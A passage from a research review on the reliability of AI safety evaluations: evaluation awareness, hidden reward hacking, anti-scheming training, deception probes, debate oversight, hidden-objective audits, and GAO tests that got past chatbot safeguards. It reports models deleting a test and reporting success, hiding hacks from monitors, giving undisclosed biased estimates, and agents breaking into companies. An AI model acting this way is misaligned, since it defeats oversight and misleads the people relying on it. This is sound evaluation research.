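so only a change of about 20 points would be significant, even if all 50 audits were independent. The judge also still identified the improved audits about two thirds of the time. Kissane and colleagues note that a model might change its behavior only when it is almost certain that a situation is real.

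Realistic materials helped much less in a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, an event that was implausible even when the code around it was convincing. The win rate stayed near zero until a rewrite of the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real materials then raised it only to 19.3%.

The UK AI Security Institute ran into the same limit. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used an imitation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to simulate research work inside an AI company. On everyday programming tasks, the best model tested could tell the simulation from real use only 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On tasks that offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models still judged the simulation to be more test-like than real use.

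The institute found no sabotage by any of the four models it tested, including GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. An automated grader flagged some transcripts, but every flag that people checked was a false alarm. The finding is reassuring about situations that resemble these tests, but it is weaker evidence about a model that sabotages work only when it is confident it won't be noticed.

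A test can be valid even when the model suspects it is being tested. A task strange enough to make a model suspicious during an audit may also make it suspicious in real use. Kissane and colleagues found that their judge often mistook real conversations for tests when they contained harmful requests. An audit of such requests could therefore be representative even if the model suspects a test. An audit is misleading when the suspicion comes from fake-looking details that real users' tasks would not have.

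### What models say and what they represent

Developers often report how frequently a model mentions being tested, partly because this is easy to count, but a model can mention it less often and still be better at recognizing tests. In the institute's sabotage tests, the pre-release Opus 4.5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in 17.1% of cases when it reasoned before answering, compared with 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5. Yet when Souly and colleagues asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at it, by 2 to 3 percentage points in some settings.

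In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared stated and internal awareness of being tested in six models with public weights. They built a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's activations, from 16 pairs of prompts that described either a real user or an AI evaluator. They checked whether the probe could separate benchmark questions from real conversations. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random benchmark question as more test-like than a random real conversation, exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of every model, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

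The models rarely mentioned being tested. On 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark, each answered three times, at least 93.9% of every model's answers showed no sign of it. The probe's score for a question was also a poor predictor of whether the model would mention testing in its answer. Their rank correlation never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value at any layer of any model, and was mostly no stronger than for a random direction in the activations.

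Some of this mismatch could come from the measurements. A probe with an AUROC not far above 0.7 is a noisy indicator of what a model represents, and two measures cannot correlate strongly when one of them is nearly always zero. Still, the probe detected something relevant. When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of Olmo3-7B, Olmo3-32B and Qwen3-8B toward the test-like side, those three models more often mentioned being tested.

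In its Mythos Preview audits, Anthropic found a similar gap using a different method, a tool that translates activations into short descriptions. After removing transcripts that openly mentioned evaluation, it found signs that the model was aware of being tested in 7.6% of the model's turns, most of them unspoken. It found such signs in only seven of about 2,700 turns from ordinary programming sessions. Unspoken awareness was especially common in some kinds of scenario, including threats of shutdown, but the model's alignment scores on them were not obviously different.

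Unspoken awareness can accompany misconduct as well as good behavior. In one training task, Mythos Preview was told to fix five failing software tests without modifying the test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. It never mentioned grading in its written reasoning, but the descriptions of its activations mentioned worry about a penalty for deleting tests. Anthropic did not check whether this awareness caused the behavior.

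If a model rarely says it is being tested, that is therefore weak evidence that it believed the test scenarios were real. If it says so less often after training, it may suspect tests less often or may just mention its suspicions less often. Discarding the transcripts that mention testing does not fix the problem, because those in which the model suspected a test without saying so remain in the sample.

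A high count is more informative because it shows that the test often failed to look real. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests of Opus 4.6. But according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

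In later Claude models, better alignment scores can come with greater evaluation awareness, which makes it hard to say how much of the improvement would hold in real use. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 on most alignment measures but mentioned evaluation significantly more often than earlier models. Anthropic also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness and reasoning about grading in Claude Mythos 5, and says the model does not always verbalize either.

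### When a penalty hides the behavior

A Google training run shows how a measured rate can fall because the behavior becomes hidden. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not produce Gemini 4 Argon or any other released model.

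During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the 26% increase refers to the number of hacks, so that the model committed 100 at the start and 126 at the end. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed hacks would have fallen from 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would report a 61% improvement, and one who counted openly discussed hacks would report a 10% improvement, even though hacking had increased by 26%.

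Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in the other run. The comparison does not show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, because hacking can also increase during ordinary training as a model discovers flaws in its tasks. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

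A measure can also miss deception even when nobody has tried to game it. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) asked models for factual estimates while varying a detail that should not affect the answer. In one case, a user considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the investment was in Anthropic than when it was in OpenAI, and it mostly did not disclose that the choice of company had influenced its answer.

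In another case, the user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and promised to donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. Claude models often adjusted their estimates until they reached the side that triggered the donation, while repeatedly claiming to be unbiased. Any single estimate may look reasonable, so detecting this bias requires comparing answers to different versions of a question.

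Betley and colleagues found such failures in Claude models whose system cards report high overall honesty. The findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of dishonesty. The biases were often small, and some tasks were artificial. The researchers also developed most of the tasks by testing Claude models first, which makes comparisons with other companies' models unfair. The study did not compare models before and after honesty training, so it cannot show whether training moved dishonesty into these areas or had no effect on them.

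### Honesty training and deception detectors

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) tested whether honesty training had wider benefits and whether the models recognized that they were being evaluated. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI taught models written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or deliberately underperforming on tests, and trained them to reason about those principles before acting.

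The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4% across 26 evaluations chosen to differ from the training, so memorized training scenarios are a poor explanation for the drop. The training also largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had given them beforehand, although further attempts to provoke misbehavior still succeeded.

However, the models often reasoned about being tested. The researchers found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They concluded that awareness might account for part of the measured benefit. The results are consistent with a large gain in honesty, but the 97% reduction was estimated in models that often recognized the tests, and it could be smaller in models that don't suspect they are being tested.

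A deception detector can check a model's honesty without relying on what the model says. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained probes on simple examples, including statements a Llama model made when instructed to be honest or dishonest. They then tested the probes on more realistic deception, such as concealing insider trading. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses.

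The detector's accuracy held up well on unfamiliar kinds of deception, but the detector would produce many false alarms in ordinary use. If 100 of 100,000 responses were deceptive, it would catch 95 to 99 of them and also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. The researchers judged that it did not perform well enough to be a robust defense.

Evaluation awareness can distort tests of detectors too. If all the deceptive examples come from contrived scenarios and all the honest ones from everyday chat, a probe can score well by detecting that the model recognizes a test. Testing the probe on honest answers to the same contrived scenarios would expose this error. A detector may also lose its value as an independent check if developers train a model to avoid triggering it. The model could learn to deceive in ways the detector misses, much as the model in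 Google's run learned to hack without mentioning it.

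## Oversight protocols tested with human and AI judges

A person who cannot check an AI model's answer directly may still be able to follow an argument about whether it is right. Several oversight protocols, which are procedures for people or weaker models to check a stronger model's work, rely on this. Their measured benefits have gone up and down over the past few years, often because researchers changed what they compared the protocols with.

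### Debate, consultancy and the choice of baseline

In a typical debate experiment, a judge sees a question with two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Two debaters, either people or copies of an AI model, each receive one answer to defend. They write opening arguments, then reply to each other over a few rounds. The judge then picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than lying convincingly, which would make honesty the winning strategy.

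The usual comparison is consultancy, in which a single adviser defends one answer while the judge asks questions. The answer is assigned at random, so the adviser argues for the wrong one half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person weighing one model's answer is in much the same position as the judge, although an ordinary chatbot is not assigned the wrong answer half the time.

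In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), judges answered questions about short stories they could not read. The results show how much the baseline matters.

| What the judge had | Human judges' accuracy | AI judges' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and answers | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
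| The full story | about 89% or higher | 92.5% |

For AI judges, debate was 28 percentage points better than no help, 22 points better than consultancy and 17 points worse than reading the story. For human judges, it was 28 points better than no help, 10 points better than consultancy and about 1 point worse than reading the story. The last comparison uses an 89% accuracy figure for human readers from an earlier study, and Khan and colleagues expected readers to do at least that well on the questions in their own study.

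Each comparison suits a different decision. The first matters if the overseer would otherwise have to guess, and the last matters only if the overseer has the time and skill to read the evidence. Consultancy is harder to interpret because the adviser must argue for the wrong answer half the time, which lowers accuracy to exactly 50% for a judge who believes every adviser.

One alternative is open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. If the adviser chose the correct answer 84% of the time, the same gullible judge would score 84%. A debate with 75% accuracy would then look 25 points better than consultancy but 9 points worse than open consultancy.

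Another alternative is double consultancy, in which the judge reads two separate one-sided cases, one for each answer. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) compares it with debate to measure how much the debaters' replies to each other help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that double consultancy was the strongest baseline in that paper.

### The first debate experiments

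*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reported the earliest of these experiments, which found no benefit from debate. Professional writers argued for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of around 5,000 words, and picked short excerpts as evidence. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds with each story. They were more accurate when they also had the excerpts, but adding the arguments did not improve their accuracy further.

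*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counterarguments, because the writers in the team's earlier study had not replied to each other. The 16 selected judges had up to five minutes per judgment. They answered correctly 74.8% of the time with the story and excerpts alone and 72.2% after also reading the arguments and counterarguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

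In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges entirely. Most of the 19 participants came from New York University's debate team. Debaters and consultants could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Judges chose correctly in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies.

That 10-point benefit only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.04). The researchers also introduced consultancy about four months after they began collecting debates, and the pool of participants changed over that time, so practice or differences between people could account for some of the benefit.

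When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, accuracy was 78% in debates and 80% in consultancies. Debate was therefore 2 points less accurate than consultancy with GPT-4, but 10 points more accurate with skilled people. Half of that 12-point difference came from consultancy being less accurate with human consultants. When defending a wrong answer, they fooled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

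Khan and colleagues used similar questions but with AI debaters, which they made more persuasive by, for example, generating 16 versions of an argument and choosing the one that another model rated most convincing. Human judges again did 10 points better with debate than with consultancy. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

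These gains do not contradict the earlier null results, because the experiments measured different effects. Parrish and colleagues gave judges the story and the excerpts, with or without the arguments, so the comparison isolated what arguments add to evidence. In the later experiments, unaided judges had no evidence. Some of the 28-point benefit over that baseline must come from the debaters' quotations, which an honest search tool might also have supplied.

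### More tasks and a fairer adviser

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the tests to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, with AI models as both debaters and judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task. Compared with a judge answering alone, the results were mixed:

- When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, debate helped every judge except the weakest. Giving the judge the article worked better still.
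- When debaters and judge had the same text, debate brought a small benefit or none for judges of middling ability. It made the weakest judge less accurate, and also the judge that was the same model as the debaters.

They also tested open consultancy and open debate, in which one debater chooses an answer and the other has to oppose it. Judges in open consultancy trusted the adviser about equally whether the adviser was right or wrong. In open debate, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones.

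Which protocol is more accurate overall then depends on how often the stronger model is right. Suppose judges in open consultancy decide correctly 90% of the time when the stronger model is right and 20% when it is wrong, while the figures for open debate are 80% and 50%. If the model is right 88% of the time, judges are correct 82% of the time with consultancy and 76% with debate. If it is right 60% of the time, they are correct 62% of the time with consultancy and 68% with debate. The two protocols are equally accurate when the model is right 75% of the time. An overseer worried about rare but serious errors might still prefer debate in the 88% case, because overall accuracy counts every mistake equally.

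From 2022 to 2024, studies of debate first measured no benefit, then a large one, then one that depended on the task. These results don't show a steady decline under better testing.

### Debate in 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) used open consultancy, a relatively demanding baseline, on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. One model proposed a solution, and a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree with it. The score weighted performance on correct and incorrect solutions equally.

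Debate raised that score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of stronger and weaker models and made no significant difference for the other two. One of the 14-point gains fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge a simpler prompt. Debate worked about equally well with both prompts, but consultancy worked better with the simpler one, so the first prompt had made debate's benefit look larger.

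Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs of models. In the correct verdicts reviewed, one judge that gained nothing from debate did its own checking 67% to 82% of the time under consultancy but only 16% to 31% of the time under debate, where it mostly summarized the critic's argument. A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable.

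*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement together. With the weakest judge, the cooperative format did 6.3% better than debate, but with stronger judges it did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from a single pair of advisers.

Most of these experiments used debate only to reach a verdict, but its original purpose was to train models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker model, the judge, as the reward. In one version, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, a second copy of the model first criticized the solution, and earned more reward the less the judge believed the solution was correct. In both versions, the researchers used the correct answers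 only to measure progress.

Without the critic, the model soon learned to fool the judge, often by writing comments that impersonated the judge. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% before declining. With the critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

Comparing the two peaks shows a benefit of only 2 points, but the benefit grows as training continues. A comparison later in training is arguably more useful, because a developer without an answer key could not tell when to stop training.

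The method needed careful tuning. Without a word limit, the critic won almost every time by swaying the judge with long arguments. Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent study in which debate training raised accuracy but critics increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. That study used easier problems, which its model could mostly solve before training, and Kenton and colleagues think this is why the other team weakened the model by limiting how long it could reason.

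New evidence from human judges is fairly encouraging. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments under five protocols. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy.

The debate group started 10 points less accurate than the consultancy group, so it had more mistakes to correct. Final accuracy differed by only 9 points, with a standard error of about 7 points given roughly 100 people per protocol. The evidence that accuracy improved within the debate group is therefore stronger than the evidence that debate works better than consultancy.

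AI judges in the same study gained less consistently. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance. Both models made far fewer errors than the human judges to begin with. When Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold a prior belief that was false half the time, accuracy started near 50%, and two of five leading models improved significantly, by 7 and 10 points. A low starting point may explain some, but not all, of the difference between human and AI judges.

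At the end of 2026, debate looks useful when one side has evidence or ability that the judge lacks and the judge can check what that side says. It remains largely untested on questions without a clear right answer, such as whether a research plan is wise. Overseers may need the most help with these questions.

### A blind search for a hidden objective

Overseers may also need to find out why a model behaves as it does, but they can rarely check their explanation against a known answer. Anthropic made this check possible in 2025 by building a model with a known flaw. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game in which one group of researchers trained the model in secret and four other teams investigated it.

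The flaw involved reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high scores to any recipe containing chocolate. They taught the model about all 52 through made-up documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also began exploiting the other five, which suggests it had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models. They also trained it to conceal this objective.

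Each team first did an open-ended investigation, then received one example of the model's odd behavior and had to explain its cause and list other behaviors with the same cause. Three teams had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and did not find the objective.

Blinding prevents auditors from steering toward an answer they already know. A researcher who knows that a model is trying to please reward models will probably search for that phrase, notice the relevant documents and credit whichever tool found them. Marks and colleagues also studied eight auditing techniques without blinding, which let them analyze each one more closely but gave weaker evidence about what an auditor would find without knowing the answer in advance.

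A blind test can show that a method works, but showing that it works better than a simpler one requires a baseline. In the fastest success, one researcher found the crucial training documents in 90 minutes using sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. Anthropic's accompanying post, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, reports that an ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same prompt, later worked equally well. In another test, which started from a recipe with unwanted chocolate, the autoencoders pointed to the reward-model errors, while a search returned only more recipes.

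A single game with four teams cannot give a reliable success rate. With three successes in three attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends down to 29%. The game is also weak evidence for the value of data access. If one team had been bound to fail for an unrelated reason, it had a one-in-four chance of being the team without the data. The teams also differed in size and experience.

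The documents explaining the flaw made the task easier than a real audit might be, since a real model could acquire a bad objective from many scattered influences. Training the model to hide its objective made the task harder. All four teams examined the same flawed model, so the game did not measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a sound model.

### Safety leads and group chats in AI teams

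Developers increasingly divide work among several AI agents, which could in principle catch each other's mistakes. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents running the same model. Most of the teams did worse on safety, and the researchers tried several ways of reorganizing them.

In one task, agents built software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were instructed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost under $1,000 per patient, but doing both was impossible. The standard team had eight programmers and a manager who divided up the work. The table shows how much each change raised the share of sepsis cases caught, across five Claude models.

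| Change to the standard team | Gain in points | Share of the gain linked to testing, finding and fixing harm |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not significant) | 74% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 6% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 76% |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 62% |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 84% |

The safety lead was a programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change anyone's code. The safety document was a specification the manager wrote before assigning the work. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system.

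The last column comes from an analysis of the agents' transcripts. Teams tested the complete system less often than single agents did, noticed harmful results less often, and were more likely to ignore them or leave them to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility. A safety lead appears to counteract it, while the document seems to make agents more cautious without making them check more. The researchers did not vary these behaviors experimentally, so other differences between the runs may explain part of the link.

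The averages combine very different results across models and tasks. On the sepsis task, a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents scored 59 points below a single agent. The gap for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only about 1 point, which left little room for a safety lead to improve the team's score. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

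The lead and the document each helped alone, but combining them helped most consistently. Even the combination left Claude Opus 4.6 teams 8 points below a single agent on the news task. In a third set of tests, on writing consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised Claude Opus 4.1 teams above the single-agent score. Several other models had little gap between team and single-agent scores to begin with.

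Srinivasan and colleagues also compared the teams with a single agent whose prompt emphasized safety. Without this comparison, readers could not tell whether a new team structure helped more than a reminder about safety would have.

A higher safety score is not necessarily a better result overall. Software that treated every patient for sepsis would catch every case at a cost of $4,000 each, so the gains in the table partly reflect a shift toward caution. The researchers also chose the two software tasks because earlier work had found that teams did worse on them. The results therefore show which changes can help teams with such a problem, but they are a poor guide to how often teams have one.

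## Evidence from deployed systems and from trials with people

After releasing a model, an AI company can count the harmful answers in real conversations, but it cannot observe how many there would have been without the safeguards, because nearly every user gets the same ones. Outsiders usually cannot count the harmful answers at all, because the conversations are private. Evidence about safeguards in real use therefore comes mostly from company disclosures, occasional outside tests and comparisons between successive models.

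### Results before and after safeguards

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2025) reviewed what leading AI companies disclosed about safety. It found that companies rarely tested a model both before and after adding safeguards, and that many of their results were too vague to inform policy. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a shorter account by the same researchers, credits OpenAI with reporting results from before and after safeguards for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported on the dangerous abilities of Claude 3 and 3.5 before safeguards, and Google had reported only on Gemini 1.5's behavior after them.

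A model may give few dangerous answers because it refuses or because it knows too little, so a test of compliance or knowledge alone can mislead. Bowen and colleagues showed this with questions about chemistry. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70% to 75% correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests built from those questions and o1 with fewer than 15%. Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the knowledge questions correctly. These figures don't measure the effect of any safeguard, because they don't compare the same model with and without it.

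Some system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, now come closer to this. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards scored far higher than the older Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of skills such as exploiting software flaws. Claude Fable 5, its counterpart for general use, performed about as well as Opus 4.8 because its classifiers detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to that model. The comparison shows that the classifiers have a large effect on direct requests. It doesn't measure their effect on people trying to evade them, which Anthropic examined separately by having testers attack the classifiers.

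Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The fully trained version refused, but a "helpful-only" version fell well short of the necessary ability, so refusal was not yet preventing much harm of this kind. Anthropic also found that the safety instructions in its website's system message made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did through the API without a system message. Anthropic reports a similar benefit for Claude Mythos 5.1.

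OpenAI's system cards are less consistent on this point. For GPT-5, OpenAI compared a newer method, which trains the model to give safe, helpful answers, with training that relies on refusals. The newer method did better both in controlled experiments and in comparisons of released models, though the released models differ in many ways. For GPT-5.5 Instant, however, OpenAI ran its disallowed-content tests without the safeguards that surround the model in its products, so the results don't measure what those safeguards add. OpenAI (2026) also states that system-card results describe offline tests unless otherwise noted.

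A deployed safeguard can also change after its evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update, meant to reduce false alarms, that cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. That figure does not show whether the number of dangerous requests getting through also rose. An estimate of the original safeguard's benefit would need rechecking before anyone applied it to the updated product.

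### Covert tests of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office, which carries out investigations for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. *Artificial Intelligence*, its report released that November, describes the four tests, one on each platform. Two concerned an attack meant to cause mass casualties, and two an attack on the electrical grid. Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing or by suspending an account. The investigators got past them each time and, in under 12 hours per platform, obtained information that they judged could feasibly be used to plan an attack.

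In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a commentary on the full report, Brinsa (2026) adds that prewritten prompts failed on all four platforms, and that the investigators succeeded only after adapting to the answers they received. An evaluation that used only the prewritten prompts would have given all four platforms a perfect score. Fixed attacks similarly made jailbreak defenses look stronger than they were, until adaptive attackers broke them.

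The four tests show that the versions of these products available to ordinary subscribers could fail against a persistent investigator, but they provide little information about how often. The investigators succeeded in all four attempts, so the 95% confidence interval for their success rate extends down to about 40%, assuming the attempts were independent. The results also cannot be used to rank the companies, because GAO tried each platform once, gave the platforms different scenarios and did not publish which result belonged to which platform.

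The tests also do not measure how much the safeguards helped, because none included an unprotected model for comparison. GAO says the information was not new but that the platforms assembled it within hours instead of weeks or months. None of the four tests included a person doing the task with only a search engine, so the time saving is a judgment rather than a measured difference.

A measured failure rate can depend heavily on the unit counted. According to Brinsa, OpenAI told GAO that it had reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the investigation and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. GAO counted the same investigation as one failure out of one. Both counts can be accurate, since a long conversation may yield a usable plan even if nearly every answer in it is acceptable. For the risk GAO was studying, the outcome of the whole conversation is the more relevant measure.

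The companies say they have changed their products since the spring. GAO could test that by repeating its investigation on the current versions, although investigators who already knew what had worked would have an advantage.

### Safeguards that are switched off

Poor delivery can erase a safeguard's benefit, just as it can a social program's. In the Fortune article *'We can't trust them completely'*, Gioino (October 2026) reported that AI companies often run their most powerful models internally with key safeguards off. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, gave this warning at a press briefing on September 29. Gioino describes the paper they had published the day before as being about a future risk, that AI could rapidly speed up its own development, so the claim about current practice rests on their remarks and on what the companies have disclosed. Chan said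 that missing safeguards were potentially a factor in some recent incidents but did not name any.

The companies' disclosures are more specific. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during a test in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that when its Claude models broke into three companies during testing, they lacked the monitoring and classifiers used on public versions. These statements confirm the gap in these tests, but they do not show how often employees use unprotected models for everyday work.

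It is also unclear whether the public safeguards would have prevented the break-ins. A classifier built to recognize a user's dangerous request may not recognize an agent that exceeds its instructions. According to Gioino, OpenAI's report showed that its monitoring had failed to flag the agents' actions.

Some of these gaps are deliberate, for a good reason. Bowen and colleagues want companies to report tests of models with their safeguards off. A company that runs these tests needs some other protection, such as a test environment the model cannot leave, and in these incidents that protection failed too.

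### Failure rates in tests and in real conversations

OpenAI has published the most direct comparison between test results and real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. An AI grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior in the answers.

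They compared failure rates in real use with results on the Challenging Prompts tests in OpenAI's system cards. These tests use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Failures are far more common on such prompts, and OpenAI warns in its card for GPT-5.4 that the error rates do not represent average traffic. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed hateful content in 5.7% of these tests, almost 150 times the rate of 0.039% in real answers.

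A test can exaggerate the failure rate and still measure improvement correctly. The table, calculated from Williams and colleagues' figures, shows how the rate of each kind of disallowed content changed from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

| Disallowed content | Change on hard prompts | Change in real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | −90% | −23% |
| Hate | −87% | −53% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | −53% | −44% |
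| Violent wrongdoing | −49% | +26% |
| Sexual content | −41% | +67% |
| Violence | −37% | +1% |
| Harassment | −35% | −20% |
| Self-harm | −35% | −9% |

Each of the eight improvements was smaller or absent in real conversations. In a ninth category, extremism, neither model failed on the hard prompts, but the failure rate in real conversations fell from 2.0 to 0.8 per 100,000 answers.

The other releases complicate this apparently strong support for the idea that safety benefits shrink under more realistic evaluation. Across three model changes, the hard prompts showed 10 improvements, all of which shrank or disappeared in real use, and 14 deteriorations, 11 of which shrank or reversed. The hard prompts therefore seem to have exaggerated change in both directions. Chance probably contributed, since large changes on a noisy test tend to be partly luck. Any change in training may also have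 a larger effect on a model's responses to prompts near the edge of what it will refuse.

None of these figures isolates the effect of a safety intervention, because successive models differ in many other ways. Real conversations also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates often varied more during a single model's release than between one model and the next, although updates to the system message may explain some of this. Simply comparing traffic before and after a launch is therefore a poor guide to what would have happened without it.

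In their proposed solution, deployment simulation, they take real conversations with an older model, delete its last answer and have the new model write a replacement. The share of bad replacements is their forecast of the new model's failure rate after release. In 13 cases, the real rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The forecast got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, and the hard prompts did so in 7. Three of the hard prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where those prompts never produced a failure.

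After seeing the GPT-5.4 results, the researchers discovered a programming error that had weakened the forecasts based on hard prompts. Correcting it cut deployment simulation's average advantage over those forecasts by about a third on their preregistered scoring rule. Deployment simulation also did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same, though it did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed most.

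OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7 in 100,000. Some errors were much larger. One misbehavior, using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search, was 21 times as common in real use as predicted. The researchers attribute most of that error to differences between the simulated setup and the real product.

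Deployment simulation largely avoids the problem of evaluation awareness. When asked to tell tests from real use, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and nearly 100% of traditional tests. But the method covers only ordinary, fairly common failures. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so it provides little evidence about a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million messages. The study also left out business customers and conversations with attached files.

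Outsiders can use a rougher version. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replaced the private conversations with about 100,000 from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting estimates were usually within a factor of about three of the real rates. But for misbehavior involving agents and tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for other kinds, because these older conversations contain little use of agents or tools.

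The same technique could measure a safeguard's effect directly. A company could replay one set of real conversations through two copies of a model that are identical except that only one has the safeguard. This would combine realistic prompts with the missing evidence of how the model would respond without the safeguard.

### A trial of AI help with laboratory biology

More rigorous evaluation can lower estimates of danger as well as benefit. According to METR, which evaluates AI models, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Many people worried that such models could help a beginner make a virus, but answering questions is different from doing laboratory work.

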